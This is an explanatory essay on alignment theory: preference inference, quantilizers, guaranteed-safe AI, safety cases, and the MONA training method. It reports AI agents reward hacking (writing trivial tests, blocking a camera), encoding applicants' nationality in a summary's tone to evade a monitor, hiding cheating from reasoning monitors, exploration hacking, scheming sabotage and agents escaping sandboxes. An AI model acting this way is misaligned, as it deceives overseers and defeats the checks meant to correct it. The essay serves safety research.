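Many researchers would like an AI to learn what people want by watching what they do, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. But people often choose badly, so the AI has to work out both what a person wants and how the person turns wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the second of these a planner, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases. A planner *p* and a reward function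 *R* explain a policy π if *p*(*R*) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the AI has perfect knowledge of the environment and of what the person would do in every situation. They then prove that any reward function can explain any policy, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always return that policy.

For example, suppose Maria eats fruit after dinner when she is rested and cake when she is tired. At least five explanations fit this behavior.

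| What Maria wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Fruit, always | Well when rested, badly when tired |
| Fruit when rested, cake when tired | Always well |
| Nothing in particular | By habit |
| Cake when rested, fruit when tired | Always badly |
| Cake, always | Badly when rested, well when tired |

An AI that buys her groceries should leave out the cake if the first explanation is right, buy both foods if the second is, and leave out the fruit if the last is. Watching more dinners won't help the AI tell which explanation is right, because it already knows what she would eat at each of them.

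The second explanation rewards the agent for whatever it does, which is the same trick that made every behaviour maximise some utility function. The trick was a problem for people who wanted to predict something from utility maximisation, but it is legitimate here because a counterexample can be artificial.

Choosing the wrong explanation can lead to high regret, which is the difference between the reward a policy earns and the most that any policy could have earned. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and others, which implies that whatever an AI does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest possible regret. For example, if an AI chooses between two options with rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2. An AI that knows nothing about what the person wants can limit its expected regret to 1 by tossing a coin, and no policy can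 guarantee less.

### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right explanation

Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and scientists choose among them by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the same preference tends to favour the sillier explanations of Maria rather than exclude them. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

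Any planner and reward function that explain a policy contain enough information to reproduce it, since a short program can apply one to the other. So no explanation can be much simpler than the policy. The silly explanations consist of the policy and a brief instruction, such as "ignore the reward", so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. As a made-up example, if Maria's policy takes 1,000,000 bits to describe, and the short program and the brief instruction take 100 bits each, every explanation needs at least 999,900 bits, and the silly ones need only 1,000,100.

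A sensible explanation probably needs more, because it has to specify how biased Maria is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation would have to separate desire from bias in every such purchase. It would also depend on who was judging, since Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture. Proving it would require a formal definition of "sensible", which would probably solve the original problem.

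Simplicity also does little to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If we put a minus sign in front of Maria's rewards and another inside her planner, the two cancel. The last explanation in the table is the first one with these minus signs added. Armstrong and Mindermann treat explanations that differ by only a few bits as tied, but small differences can matter. If the minus signs add ten bits, a rule that halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit would make the shorter one about 1,000 times as probable. But the lengths depend on the programming language, and the sensible explanation is not guaranteed to be the shorter one.

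### Adding what behaviour leaves out

The argument counts against any method that tries to discover what people want from behaviour and simplicity alone. A new architecture can't fix such a method, and neither can more data, because the AI in the proof already knew the whole policy.

Still, people do work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what humans are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. AI developers already make one such assumption when they train a reward model on people's comparisons, namely that raters usually prefer the better answer. This is sometimes false, as when raters can't check a proof, but it rules out the possibility that raters always pick the worse answer on purpose.

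Another possibility is to look inside the person or machine. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has an excellent hand, he is playing very confidently, and she calls his bet. She might want his money and think, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she might want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he will probably win. Anyone who could read her decision procedure would see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's confidence. But they would have to know what each part of the procedure stands for, which is hard to establish for a brain or a neural network.

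Reading Alice's mind requires a strong assumption about internals, so critics of weak assumptions could fairly take this as support. But the impossibility result, which assumed nothing about internals, gives researchers a reason to study them instead of collecting more data on behaviour.

### A guarantee for a restrained optimiser

Weak assumptions can also yield positive guarantees. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced Jessica Taylor's proposal for agents called quantilizers, which would be less ambitious than, for example, an AI that maximises its stock-market winnings with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

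A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, the probability that a trusted process would choose each action. For the stock market, this process could be a competent human trader. The quantilizer ranks the actions by a proxy such as expected profit and keeps the top fraction *q* of the base distribution. It then picks one of those actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. With *q* = 0.01, it samples from the top 1% of the human's distribution of trades, ranked by expected profit. If *q* is 1, it imitates the human, and as *q* approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser.

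Let γ(*a*) be the base probability of action *a*, and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. Keeping only a fraction *q* of the distribution multiplies the probability of each surviving action by 1/*q*, and the discarded actions drop to zero. No action's probability therefore rises by more than a factor of 1/*q*. For any cost *c*(*a*) that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]$$

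If the base distribution has an expected cost of 0.000001 and *q* is 0.01, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 0.0001. For example, if a market crash has a cost of 1 and anything else has a cost of 0, a quantilizer based on a trader who has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a crash has at most a one-in-10,000 chance of causing one.

The inequality holds for every non-negative cost function, including those that count harms the operators never thought of, so nobody has to write the cost function down. It also holds however bad the proxy is and however heavy-tailed its errors are. The costs have to be non-negative because otherwise harms and benefits could cancel out in the base distribution, and a quantilizer might keep only the harms.

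Best-of-*n* sampling has a similar guarantee. A language model's answer can be chosen only if it appears among the *n* samples, and the probability of that is at most *n* times the probability of drawing it in a single sample. Keeping the best of 100 answers therefore multiplies the expected harm by at most 100, the same bound as for a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01.

### Where the quantilizer's bound weakens

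The guarantee is relative to the base distribution, so the base has to be safe. If human traders caused a crash one time in a hundred, the bound on the quantilizer's chance of causing one would be 1, which rules nothing out. If the only evidence is trials without a failure, it takes about three million of them to reach 95% confidence that a base fails less than once in a million times. If the base is a neural network trained to imitate traders, the operators also have to worry about rare actions that the network might take but no trader would.

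The cap applies to successes as well as failures. Suppose a human scientist has a one-in-a-billion chance of proposing a plan that would cure some disease. A quantilizer based on that scientist, with *q* = 0.01, has at most a one-in-ten-million chance. Lowering *q* allows more improvement over the human but weakens the protection.

The factor can also compound when an agent quantilizes each step separately. Suppose that three particular trades on three consecutive days would together crash the market, and that a human makes each of them with an independent probability of 0.01. The human's chance of causing the crash is one in a million. Now suppose these trades are also the most profitable ones available. An agent that quantilizes each day with *q* = 0.01 will make all three for certain. Over *T* such steps, the general bound is

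$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] \;\le\; \left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^{T}\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]$$

and here the factor is 100³, or one million.

If the agent instead quantilizes once, over complete three-day plans, the chance of a crash is at most 0.0001 again. It then has to rank whole plans, which is harder. It could also keep choosing step by step but optimise much less at each one. To limit the total factor to 100 over 1,000 steps, *q* would have to be about 0.995, so the agent could discard only the worst 0.5% of the base distribution each time. (When each day's harm depends only on that day's trade, the harms simply add up, and the factor stays at 100.)

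A quantilizer is therefore a counterexample to the claim that weak assumptions yield no guarantees, but it suits tasks that a trusted process already does fairly well. It is much less useful for a long project that no human could carry out.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

For more ambitious systems, some researchers would accept much heavier assumptions in return for a stronger guarantee. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches built from three components:

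- A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world, including what its makers are uncertain about.
- A safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. Where this is too hard, it may produce a bound on the probability of failure instead.

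Dalrymple and colleagues think that testing alone cannot provide enough assurance. They point out that evaluators spent months on ChatGPT before its release, and users got round its safety precautions within a day. (Dalrymple was then at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which set up a programme called Safeguarded AI to pursue the approach.)

Consider an AI that controls a patient's insulin pump. Each component needs its own assumptions.

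| Component | For the insulin pump | What people have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| World model | How doses, meals and exercise change blood sugar | It includes every relevant influence, and the patient's body stays within the range it allows |
| Safety specification | Blood sugar never falls below a certain level | A patient whose pump meets this rule is safe |
| Verifier | A proof that the AI never orders a dose that breaks the rule | The proof is sound, and the pump runs the program that people verified |

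If the modellers forgot about alcohol, which can lower blood sugar, the proof would still be valid, but the patient might collapse after drinking.

The strong assumptions here are about the environment and what people want from the system, and none of the assumptions is about how the AI works. Dalrymple and colleagues are explicitly agnostic about how developers produce the AI, and a guarantee can hold even if nobody can interpret its internals.

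Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on a scale from 0 to 5, according to how much safety each would provide if it worked. Level 0 has no world model, and people's assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data. Level 3 is a causal model that human experts have fully audited. At level 4, modellers formally verify that their model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 has no world model either, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

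The most secure guarantee on the scale requires the weakest assumptions about the environment, but few specifications can be proved that way. An engineer might prove that an insulin pump's program never orders more than ten units in an hour, whatever happens outside the program. Nobody could prove that the patient stays healthy in every possible environment, because ten units would be fatal in some of them.

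Specifications get harder to write as the AI's job gets broader. Engineers routinely write them for robots that must avoid collisions. It is much less clear how to specify that a chatbot should never give harmful advice, because whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to find out what it believes. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem applies to one of the obvious ways of training a model to report its beliefs.

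### Can anyone validate the world model?

The usual objection is that a proof about a model is only as good as the model, and nobody can show that a model of an economy or a human mind is good enough. Modellers can compare its predictions with past data, but the future may differ from the past, especially if powerful AI changes the world. Dalrymple and colleagues say people should assume such changes will happen. A sceptic can then object that the guarantee depends on the same kind of extrapolation that made testing inadequate.

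Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include uncertainty about itself. If a policy is provably safe in the model for *n* steps, and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, the policy should be safe in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000, this bound is 99% for 100 steps, 90% for 1,000 and 37% for 10,000. The formula is sensible, but it requires a value for ε, and critics doubt that anyone could know that value for a model of society.

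Modellers can sometimes avoid estimating probabilities by listing what people might do and verifying that the AI is safe in every case. Suppose a delivery robot needs one second and one metre to stop, and nearby pedestrians can run at up to 3 metres per second. If the robot brakes whenever someone comes within 4 metres, it will have stopped by the time anyone reaches it, and the modellers don't have to predict where pedestrians will go. If they allow for sprinters who run at 9 metres per second, the distance grows to 10 metres, and the robot may never get down a busy street. Assuming less about pedestrians makes the guarantee safer to rely on but the robot less useful.

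Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI could seriously endanger humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably. They think that if an AI can do this, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. The theorem by Richens and colleagues gives this some support by showing that agents good at long and varied tasks have learned a model of their environment. But that model may be badly wrong about rare events, and people may be unable to read it. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a model of human behaviour might have to sacrifice either accuracy or interpretability. An attacker also needs less knowledge than a verifier, who has to understand the whole system rather than a single weakness in it.

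Their last reply is that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world that might be false, and a world model just makes those beliefs explicit. This is true, even for critics who would rather rely on testing, but the beliefs may not be equally risky. A quantilizer's operators need to know how often one trusted process goes wrong, while a world model for guaranteed-safe AI is supposed to cover every potential effect that matters to the specification.

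The approach is most convincing for systems such as aircraft controllers, where engineers know or control the environment and already build such models by hand. It is least convincing for an AI that advises millions of people, because an influence missing from the model is hard to notice.

### Safety cases

Anthropic, which develops Claude, considers it "probably infeasible" to prove mathematically that an AI system will be safe in the real world. It instead recommends safety cases, which other industries use for dangerous technology. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains that in a safety case, a developer uses evidence to argue that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument divides a broad claim into narrower ones until a proof, an experiment or expert judgement can support each one.

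AI developers have begun to adopt the idea. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover training but not deployment. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run.

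In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes and said that its requirements were slowing down releases. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that OpenAI's leaders then proposed requiring companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes a set capability limit. They would base the limits mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Calculating perplexity doesn't require understanding a model's internals, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

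It matters who checks the assumptions. The managers with a veto work for the company that wants to train the model, and outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published perplexity figures. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue more generally that safety cases for AI alignment have diverged from the safety-critical practice they borrow from.

### A safety case based on debate

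The UK AI Security Institute has sketched a safety case in which theory plays a central part. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI company that uses an AI agent to do research in an offline datacentre. The agent works for about 12 hours and sends out something like a research paper, and the operators then reset the datacentre. The concern is that the agent will sabotage the research by reporting false results without any human noticing that they are false.

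To discourage this, the developers train the agent through debates between two AI systems. A "prover" defends an answer by breaking it into smaller claims, and an "estimator" assigns probabilities to them. The debate continues into one of the smaller claims until it reaches something simple enough for a human, or a simulated human, to judge. The hope is that a false answer has to depend on some false claim that a person could recognise. The safety case makes four main claims:

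- Training has brought both systems close to their best strategies.
- Systems that play this well give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
- The error rate stays below some level ε during deployment, because training continues.
- An agent with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

For each claim in their argument, Buhl and colleagues list the evidence it needs and the "defeaters" that could undermine it. One defeater is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. They don't yet know a robust way to rule this out. They also assume that small errors in the probabilities don't change the final answer, but list no evidence for this. They conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques".

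### What a light result can do in a safety case

The claim about wrong answers needs a proof that debate gives nearly the same results as examining every possible argument and counterargument, which would take far too much computation. The proof would be about debate as a game, so it would apply to any two systems that played well enough, whatever their architecture. Theorists have already proved that debaters with unlimited computing power can settle a very large class of problems in front of a judge with far less. Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one might win with an argument whose flaw neither side can find. Buhl and colleagues hope that a newer form of debate solves this problem. If it does, whether real systems play well enough would still be an open question, but experimenters could study it separately.

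The claim that the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome can use an even lighter result. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, an average of one action in 1,000 is bad, and effective sabotage takes ten bad actions in the same run. If bad actions were independent, the chance of ten in one run would be about one in nine million. But a scheming agent could behave perfectly in nine runs and take ten bad actions in the tenth. Markov's inequality, a basic result in probability, allows for this:

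$$P(\text{at least } Z \text{ bad actions}) \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon n}{Z} = \frac{0.001 \times 1{,}000}{10} = 0.1$$

Here *n* is the number of actions and *Z* is the number needed for sabotage. The bound holds whatever the agent wants and however cleverly it times its mistakes. A 10% chance of sabotage is far too high, so the developers know they need a lower error rate. With an error rate of one bad action in a million, the bound falls to one in 10,000.

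Impossibility results help reviewers reject bad arguments. If a developer claims that an AI has learned people's values from their behaviour alone, a reviewer can cite Armstrong and Mindermann and ask what the developer assumed about human biases. Buhl and colleagues have a version of this problem in their debate sketch, because they need to show that human judges don't make too many systematic mistakes. They suggest comparing judgements with known answers in fields such as mathematics, but note that the results may not generalise to questions whose answers nobody can check.

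Separating the assumptions also limits the damage when one of them fails. The sketch assumes that the datacentre is secure. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. This makes the claim about unacceptable outcomes less credible, because an agent that escapes could do serious harm without sending out any false papers. A proof about debate would be unaffected, and developers could keep it while looking for better ways to contain the agent.

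## Whether analysis tools change designs and decisions

Reviewers can use light results to reject a bad safety case, but most safety cases for AI alignment are still sketches. A more demanding test of an analysis tool is whether it has changed what anyone built, trained or permitted. Citing the tool in a paper doesn't meet this test, and neither does using it to explain a decision already made for other reasons.

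The clearest candidate begins with causal influence diagrams and continues through a training objective published in 2022 to a training method published in 2025.

### From a diagram to a training objective

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns the diagnosis of unsafe incentives into a way of training agents. It calls part of an agent's environment "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for that part and deliberately influencing it could easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. The method aims to remove a recommender's incentive to control those beliefs, so designers don't have to decide which ones it should encourage.

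They do this by deleting the arrows through which the agent's action affects the delicate variables, and then training the agent as if the smaller diagram were correct. Each action *a* gets the score

$$\text{score}(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\right]$$

where *U* is the total reward and *Z* stands for the delicate variables. Everything else responds to *a*, but *Z* takes the values it would have had if the agent had taken some default action *ā*. No path then runs from the action through *Z* to the score, so the path test rules out an incentive to control *Z*.

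In their simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns a reward of 1 and a short route earns 10, but a person standing next to a river blocks the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates the short route as if the person were still blocking it, so that the route would earn nothing, and therefore takes the long route. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, this agent takes the short route.

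Farquhar and colleagues also tested the idea on simulated recommenders whose users gradually come to prefer whatever they see. The new objective slowed this change without noticeably reducing recommendation accuracy, but didn't stop it, because even random recommendations shifted users' preferences. Removing an incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate variables are "stable", meaning that accidental side effects are unlikely to do harm.

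The analysis also showed that six existing proposals fit the same framework, including one that rewards a recommender according to a frozen model of its users' preferences. All six make agents safe only if the delicate variables are stable, which nobody had acknowledged before. So the diagrams led to a new method and also showed that designers using the older ones should ask whether those variables are stable.

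### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by doing something its designers would not want. It focuses on hacks that take several steps, none of which would earn the high reward on its own. An early step may look harmless but keep people from noticing what happens later.

Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it gives an action credit for the rewards that come after it. In state *sᵢ*, it aims for the action that maximises

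$$r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

MONA, which stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, drops the sum over later rewards and adds an approval term:

$$r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The optimisation is short-sighted, but the agent can still learn to pursue long-term plans if the overseer approves of each step. The overseer must judge the action without observing what it leads to, because otherwise later rewards could influence training through the approval. In practice, the trainers cut each recorded run into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and apply the usual training update.

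One of the test environments is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push two boxes into the hole. Each box in the hole earns a reward of 1, and each step subtracts 0.01. If the intended route takes 5 steps and the hack takes 12, the intended route earns 0.95 and the hack earns 1.88, so ordinary training favours the hack. Under MONA, the step that blocks the camera gets no credit for the second box. It reduces the reward by 0.01, and an overseer who sees no use in blocking the camera will not add reward to offset that.

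Farquhar and colleagues state, as a theorem about causal influence diagrams, that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate state, reward and approval. The MONA agent may therefore still try to mislead the overseer about its current action.

### What the tests found

The other two environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. In one, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. A grader checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem. In the other, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the percentages for the camera environment, which come from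 data the MONA team released.

| Environment | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Trivial tests, and code that only has to pass them | Lower measured reward, but better results on hidden tests |
| Loans | A nearly perfect score, using hidden information about nationality | About 70% correct, roughly the best possible without nationality |
| Camera | Hacks in 91.5% of runs and does the intended task in 7.7% | Hacks in 0.0% of runs and does the intended task in 99.9% |

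When the problem was to sort a list, for example, the ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. Its code then returned the list unchanged, whereas the MONA agent sorted the list.

In the loan data, nationality predicted the right answer every time, while an applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The ordinary agent hardly ever triggered the monitor, but it learned to describe the same finances more harshly for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and could then recover the nationality from the tone. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed about the same.

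Both agents received the same rewards in the two language-model environments, so the different outcomes came from how training used those rewards. In one camera experiment, the researchers started with an agent that always hacked, and training with MONA made it stop. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training reinforces and doesn't just keep agents from discovering the hack.

The experiments provide less evidence about whether people could give good approval for a task they don't understand. In the camera environment, the researchers calculated the approval from a policy that already did the task as intended. In the loan environment, they tried basing approval on what happened when a frozen copy of the model made the decision. The agent learned to influence the frozen model through the tone of its summary, and the hack came back. An analyst who had drawn a diagram of this version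 could have seen the new path from the summary through the frozen model's decision to the approval.

### The cost in performance

A MONA agent will usually earn less measured reward than an ordinary one, because its training doesn't maximise the total. In the loan environment, a correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that is right 70% of the time averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, against 1 for an agent that uses nationality. The designers wanted that loss, but in other tasks they would lose good strategies that an overseer doesn't recognise. For example, the Go program AlphaGo once played a move that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved of it.

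How much MONA reduces performance depends on the overseer's approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value an expert could obtain by continuing from the next state, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert, and is therefore optimal if the expert is. The overseer may need to know a great deal to give such approval.

The researchers who proposed MONA advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, because those systems could do limited harm and developers could usually detect a hack and change the reward. They thought the method might become necessary once AI systems learned strategies that people could not evaluate.

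Heath has since tested approval from models trained on examples. One model estimated the chance that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, another estimated the chance that it belonged to a hack, and the reward was the difference between them. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of runs and did neither in the rest, so the result is little evidence about whether learned approval is safe. Heath attributes the poor performance to the very short training, which ran for 1,536 steps against about a million in the original experiments. The need for examples of hacking to train one of the two models is also a problem, because MONA's main attraction is that it should work when nobody can recognise a hack.

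### The assumptions added along the way

The path test needs a correct graph and an optimal agent. Each later step towards a usable method required more.

| Step | Assumptions it adds |
|---|---|
| Path-specific objectives | Designers know which variables are delicate, and those variables are stable. They can choose a sensible default action. They can usually simulate what would have happened under it, because experiments can't measure these effects beyond a single step. |
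| MONA | Overseers can judge single steps better than long plans. Hacks that take one step are less dangerous. Approval doesn't depend on what the action leads to. |

In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah explicitly assume that single steps are easier to judge and less dangerous. Designers can make both assumptions more plausible by choosing smaller steps, but this also restricts what the agent can learn. None of the additions requires a particular architecture, but several concern people, for example how well an overseer can foresee how an action will be used.

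Even then, MONA provides no guarantee. A sequence of steps that each look good to the overseer might happen to add up to a hack. An agent might also acquire its own goals during training and take actions that help it pursue them later. The theorem would remain true in both cases because it concerns what training rewards.

### Did the diagram come first?

Path-specific objectives came directly from the diagrams. They are defined by deleting some arrows from a graph, so the definition would be hard to state without one.

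The case is weaker for MONA. Farquhar and colleagues trace the approval idea to Paul Christiano, who proposed approval-directed agents in 2014, before anyone had defined these incentives with diagrams. Their 2025 paper first explains in ordinary words why short-sighted training should help, then formalises the explanation with a diagram. The proof is a few lines long. In the acknowledgements, they thank Tom Everitt for conversations about "applying the causal incentive diagram framework to our work", which suggests that some of the work existed before they applied the framework.

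There are also signs of influence. Sebastian Farquhar led both papers, so MONA's developers knew the earlier method well. They point out that the recommender example of Everitt and colleagues is a special case of MONA with the environment's own reward removed. Nobody has published an account of whether they would have found MONA without the diagrams. The best guess is that the diagrams gave them a familiar way to think about which influences to remove, while the main idea came from elsewhere.

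An explanation that comes late can still affect a design. A developer who understands why MONA works will know that approval must not depend on outcomes, and can check whether a proposed change adds a path from outcomes to approval. But the analysis has not yet led to a method recommended for use, because MONA has been tested but its inventors advised developers not to use it yet.

Rohin Shah, the 2025 paper's senior author, had doubts about building several levels above imprecise theories of agency. MONA is only about one level above its diagram, so it is consistent with his view.

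### Grading what a model writes

The second candidate is to keep graders from rewarding or penalising a model's written reasoning during training, a practice that a developer says it follows. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. If making the reasoning look innocent earns no reward, training is less likely to teach the model to disguise it.

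Experiments in 2025 supported this precaution. When researchers penalised models for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, some of the models kept cheating but stopped writing about it. In September 2026, OpenAI said that it does not let its graders reward or penalise a model's written reasoning.

The loan experiment, in which the agent learned to get round a monitor, offers some further support, but the monitor may not be why the agent avoided mentioning nationality. Farquhar and colleagues do draw the same lesson from it, and compare training against a weak monitor to breeding bacteria that resist antibiotics. But in one run they accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The agent still left nationality out and encoded it in the tone. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before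 training began.

The penalty can't be the whole explanation, because rewarding accurate decisions was enough to teach the agent a code. OpenAI's practice removes the direct pressure on a model's reasoning, but a reward for the final answer still reinforces whatever reasoning led to it. Developers can't simply remove this indirect pressure, because the model needs its reasoning to find the answer.

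Researchers could have used a causal influence diagram to anticipate part of the problem. If a monitor's score affects the reward, the model may have an incentive to control that score. But it could improve the score by behaving well or by hiding its bad behaviour, and the path test doesn't distinguish between the two. Experiments showed that hiding was a real possibility. Researchers therefore seem to have learned about the problem mainly from experiments, and a formal analysis would at most have helped them decide what to test.

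### When a weak conclusion is enough

Keeping graders away from written reasoning is fairly cheap, and losing the ability to monitor a dangerous model could be very costly. In a situation like this, a developer may not need a precise prediction. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a harm of size *H* that otherwise occurs with probability *p*. It pays on average if

$$pH > C, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p > \frac{C}{H}$$

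If a harm would be 100 times as bad as the precaution that prevents it, the precaution is worth taking when the probability of harm is above 1%. A proof that the probability is at least 5% is therefore enough to justify the precaution, whether the true figure is 6% or 60%.

If the harm is 4, the threshold is 25%, and the same bound is not enough to decide whether to take the precaution. The bound allows a true probability of 40%, which would make the precaution worthwhile, but also one of 10%, which would make it a waste.

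A precaution that only partly works needs a higher probability of harm to be justified. If it prevents the harm half the time, the threshold in the first case is 2%, still below 5%. A precaution can also cause harm, for example by slowing a careful developer while a careless one carries on, and that harm should be counted against it.

Tarsney makes a related point about power-seeking when he remarks that even odds would be worrying enough. At a probability of 50%, a precaution is justified whenever the harm it would prevent is more than twice as bad as the burden of taking it, and a catastrophe would easily meet that condition. But it is hard to get from his theorems to a 50% chance of harm. They concern agents with random goals that choose between two positions, and they don't establish how likely a preference for power is to lead to a catastrophe. Suppose there is an even chance that an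 AI would prefer more power. If such a preference had a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe, the overall chance of catastrophe would be 5%, which justifies the precaution in the first example. If it had a 1% chance, the overall chance would be 0.5%, which doesn't.

Many results from formalisms that assume little don't rule out an effect of zero. For example, a path in a causal influence diagram can't by itself justify a burdensome precaution, though it may justify a quick check of the system. It can also settle a choice between two otherwise equally good designs, since the one without the path avoids the incentive that the path allows.

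MONA's inventors reason similarly. They recommend ordinary training with better monitoring because the loss of performance is nearly certain, while the harm from today's undetected hacks is limited. A developer who could not tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures should decide differently.

### An easy machine and a perfect one

Researchers face similar decisions about how to spend their own time. In an online exchange about how to define alignment, a sceptic of safety proofs and a theorist disagreed about which problems to prioritise. The sceptic favoured work on AI that tries to do what its operators want, even if it sometimes fails. The theorist thought this goal was too vague and too weak, and wanted a mathematical account of safety.

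The sceptic offered an analogy. Somebody will toss a fair coin 21 times, and you have to say whether there were more heads than tails. You can't see the coin, but you can try to build a machine that reports the tosses. Machine A is easy to build and gets each toss wrong 1% of the time. Machine B is perfect, but you have only a 50% chance of finishing it in time.

If A's errors are independent, it gives you the right answer about 96.6% of the time, because a wrong report matters only when the count is close. If you try to build B, there is a 50% chance it will be ready and give you the right answer. Otherwise you have to guess, so overall you will be right 75% of the time. B is the better choice only if its chance of being ready is above about 93%. The sceptic said the example illustrates why an easy but imperfect option can be best, and isn't meant as a full model of the choice.

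The comparison between A and B depends heavily on errors being independent. An AI with a hidden flaw might fail on every toss for the same reason. If there is some chance that A is useless and leaves you guessing, A is still the better choice until that chance reaches about 46%. Someone who thinks an informal approach to alignment has an even chance of failing completely should therefore prefer B, even on the sceptic's figures.

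The sceptic's broader complaint was that theorists who study complicated environments must either prove nothing or rely on unrealistic assumptions. For example, a bridge designer might prove that a bridge can withstand any force below some limit, only for it to collapse from resonance, in which small, rhythmic pushes build up. The theorist replied that resonance follows from the equations of motion, so a proof that covered every pattern of force below the limit would also cover resonance, even if the designer had never heard of it. This reply works if designers can prove the more general result, but the sceptic's complaint still applies if they check only steady forces.

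They also disagreed about what people can learn from tests. The sceptic thought that confidence in safety often comes from trying things out, and that people extrapolate well without theorems. The theorist agreed about familiar, low-stakes tasks but thought, like Yudkowsky with his rocket to the Moon, that superintelligent AI would leave too little room for trial and error. People would then need theory to know what they can safely infer from their tests.

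The sceptic would therefore put most research effort into the approach that seems likely to remove a large share of the risk soon, then turn to the rest. The theorist agreed that time pressure might force a compromise between imperfect models, data and informal reasoning, but saw no reason to give up on realistic mathematical models so early. In the theorist's view, researchers could work towards such models while preparing fallbacks, and would probably learn something valuable even if they failed.

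If you already have machine A and then try to build machine B as well, your chance of being right rises from 96.6% to 98.3%. You could instead put that effort into improving A, and halving its error rate would raise the figure to 98.2%. Because the gains are so close, the better option is whichever takes less effort, and researchers have no reliable estimate of how much effort either would take for AI alignment.
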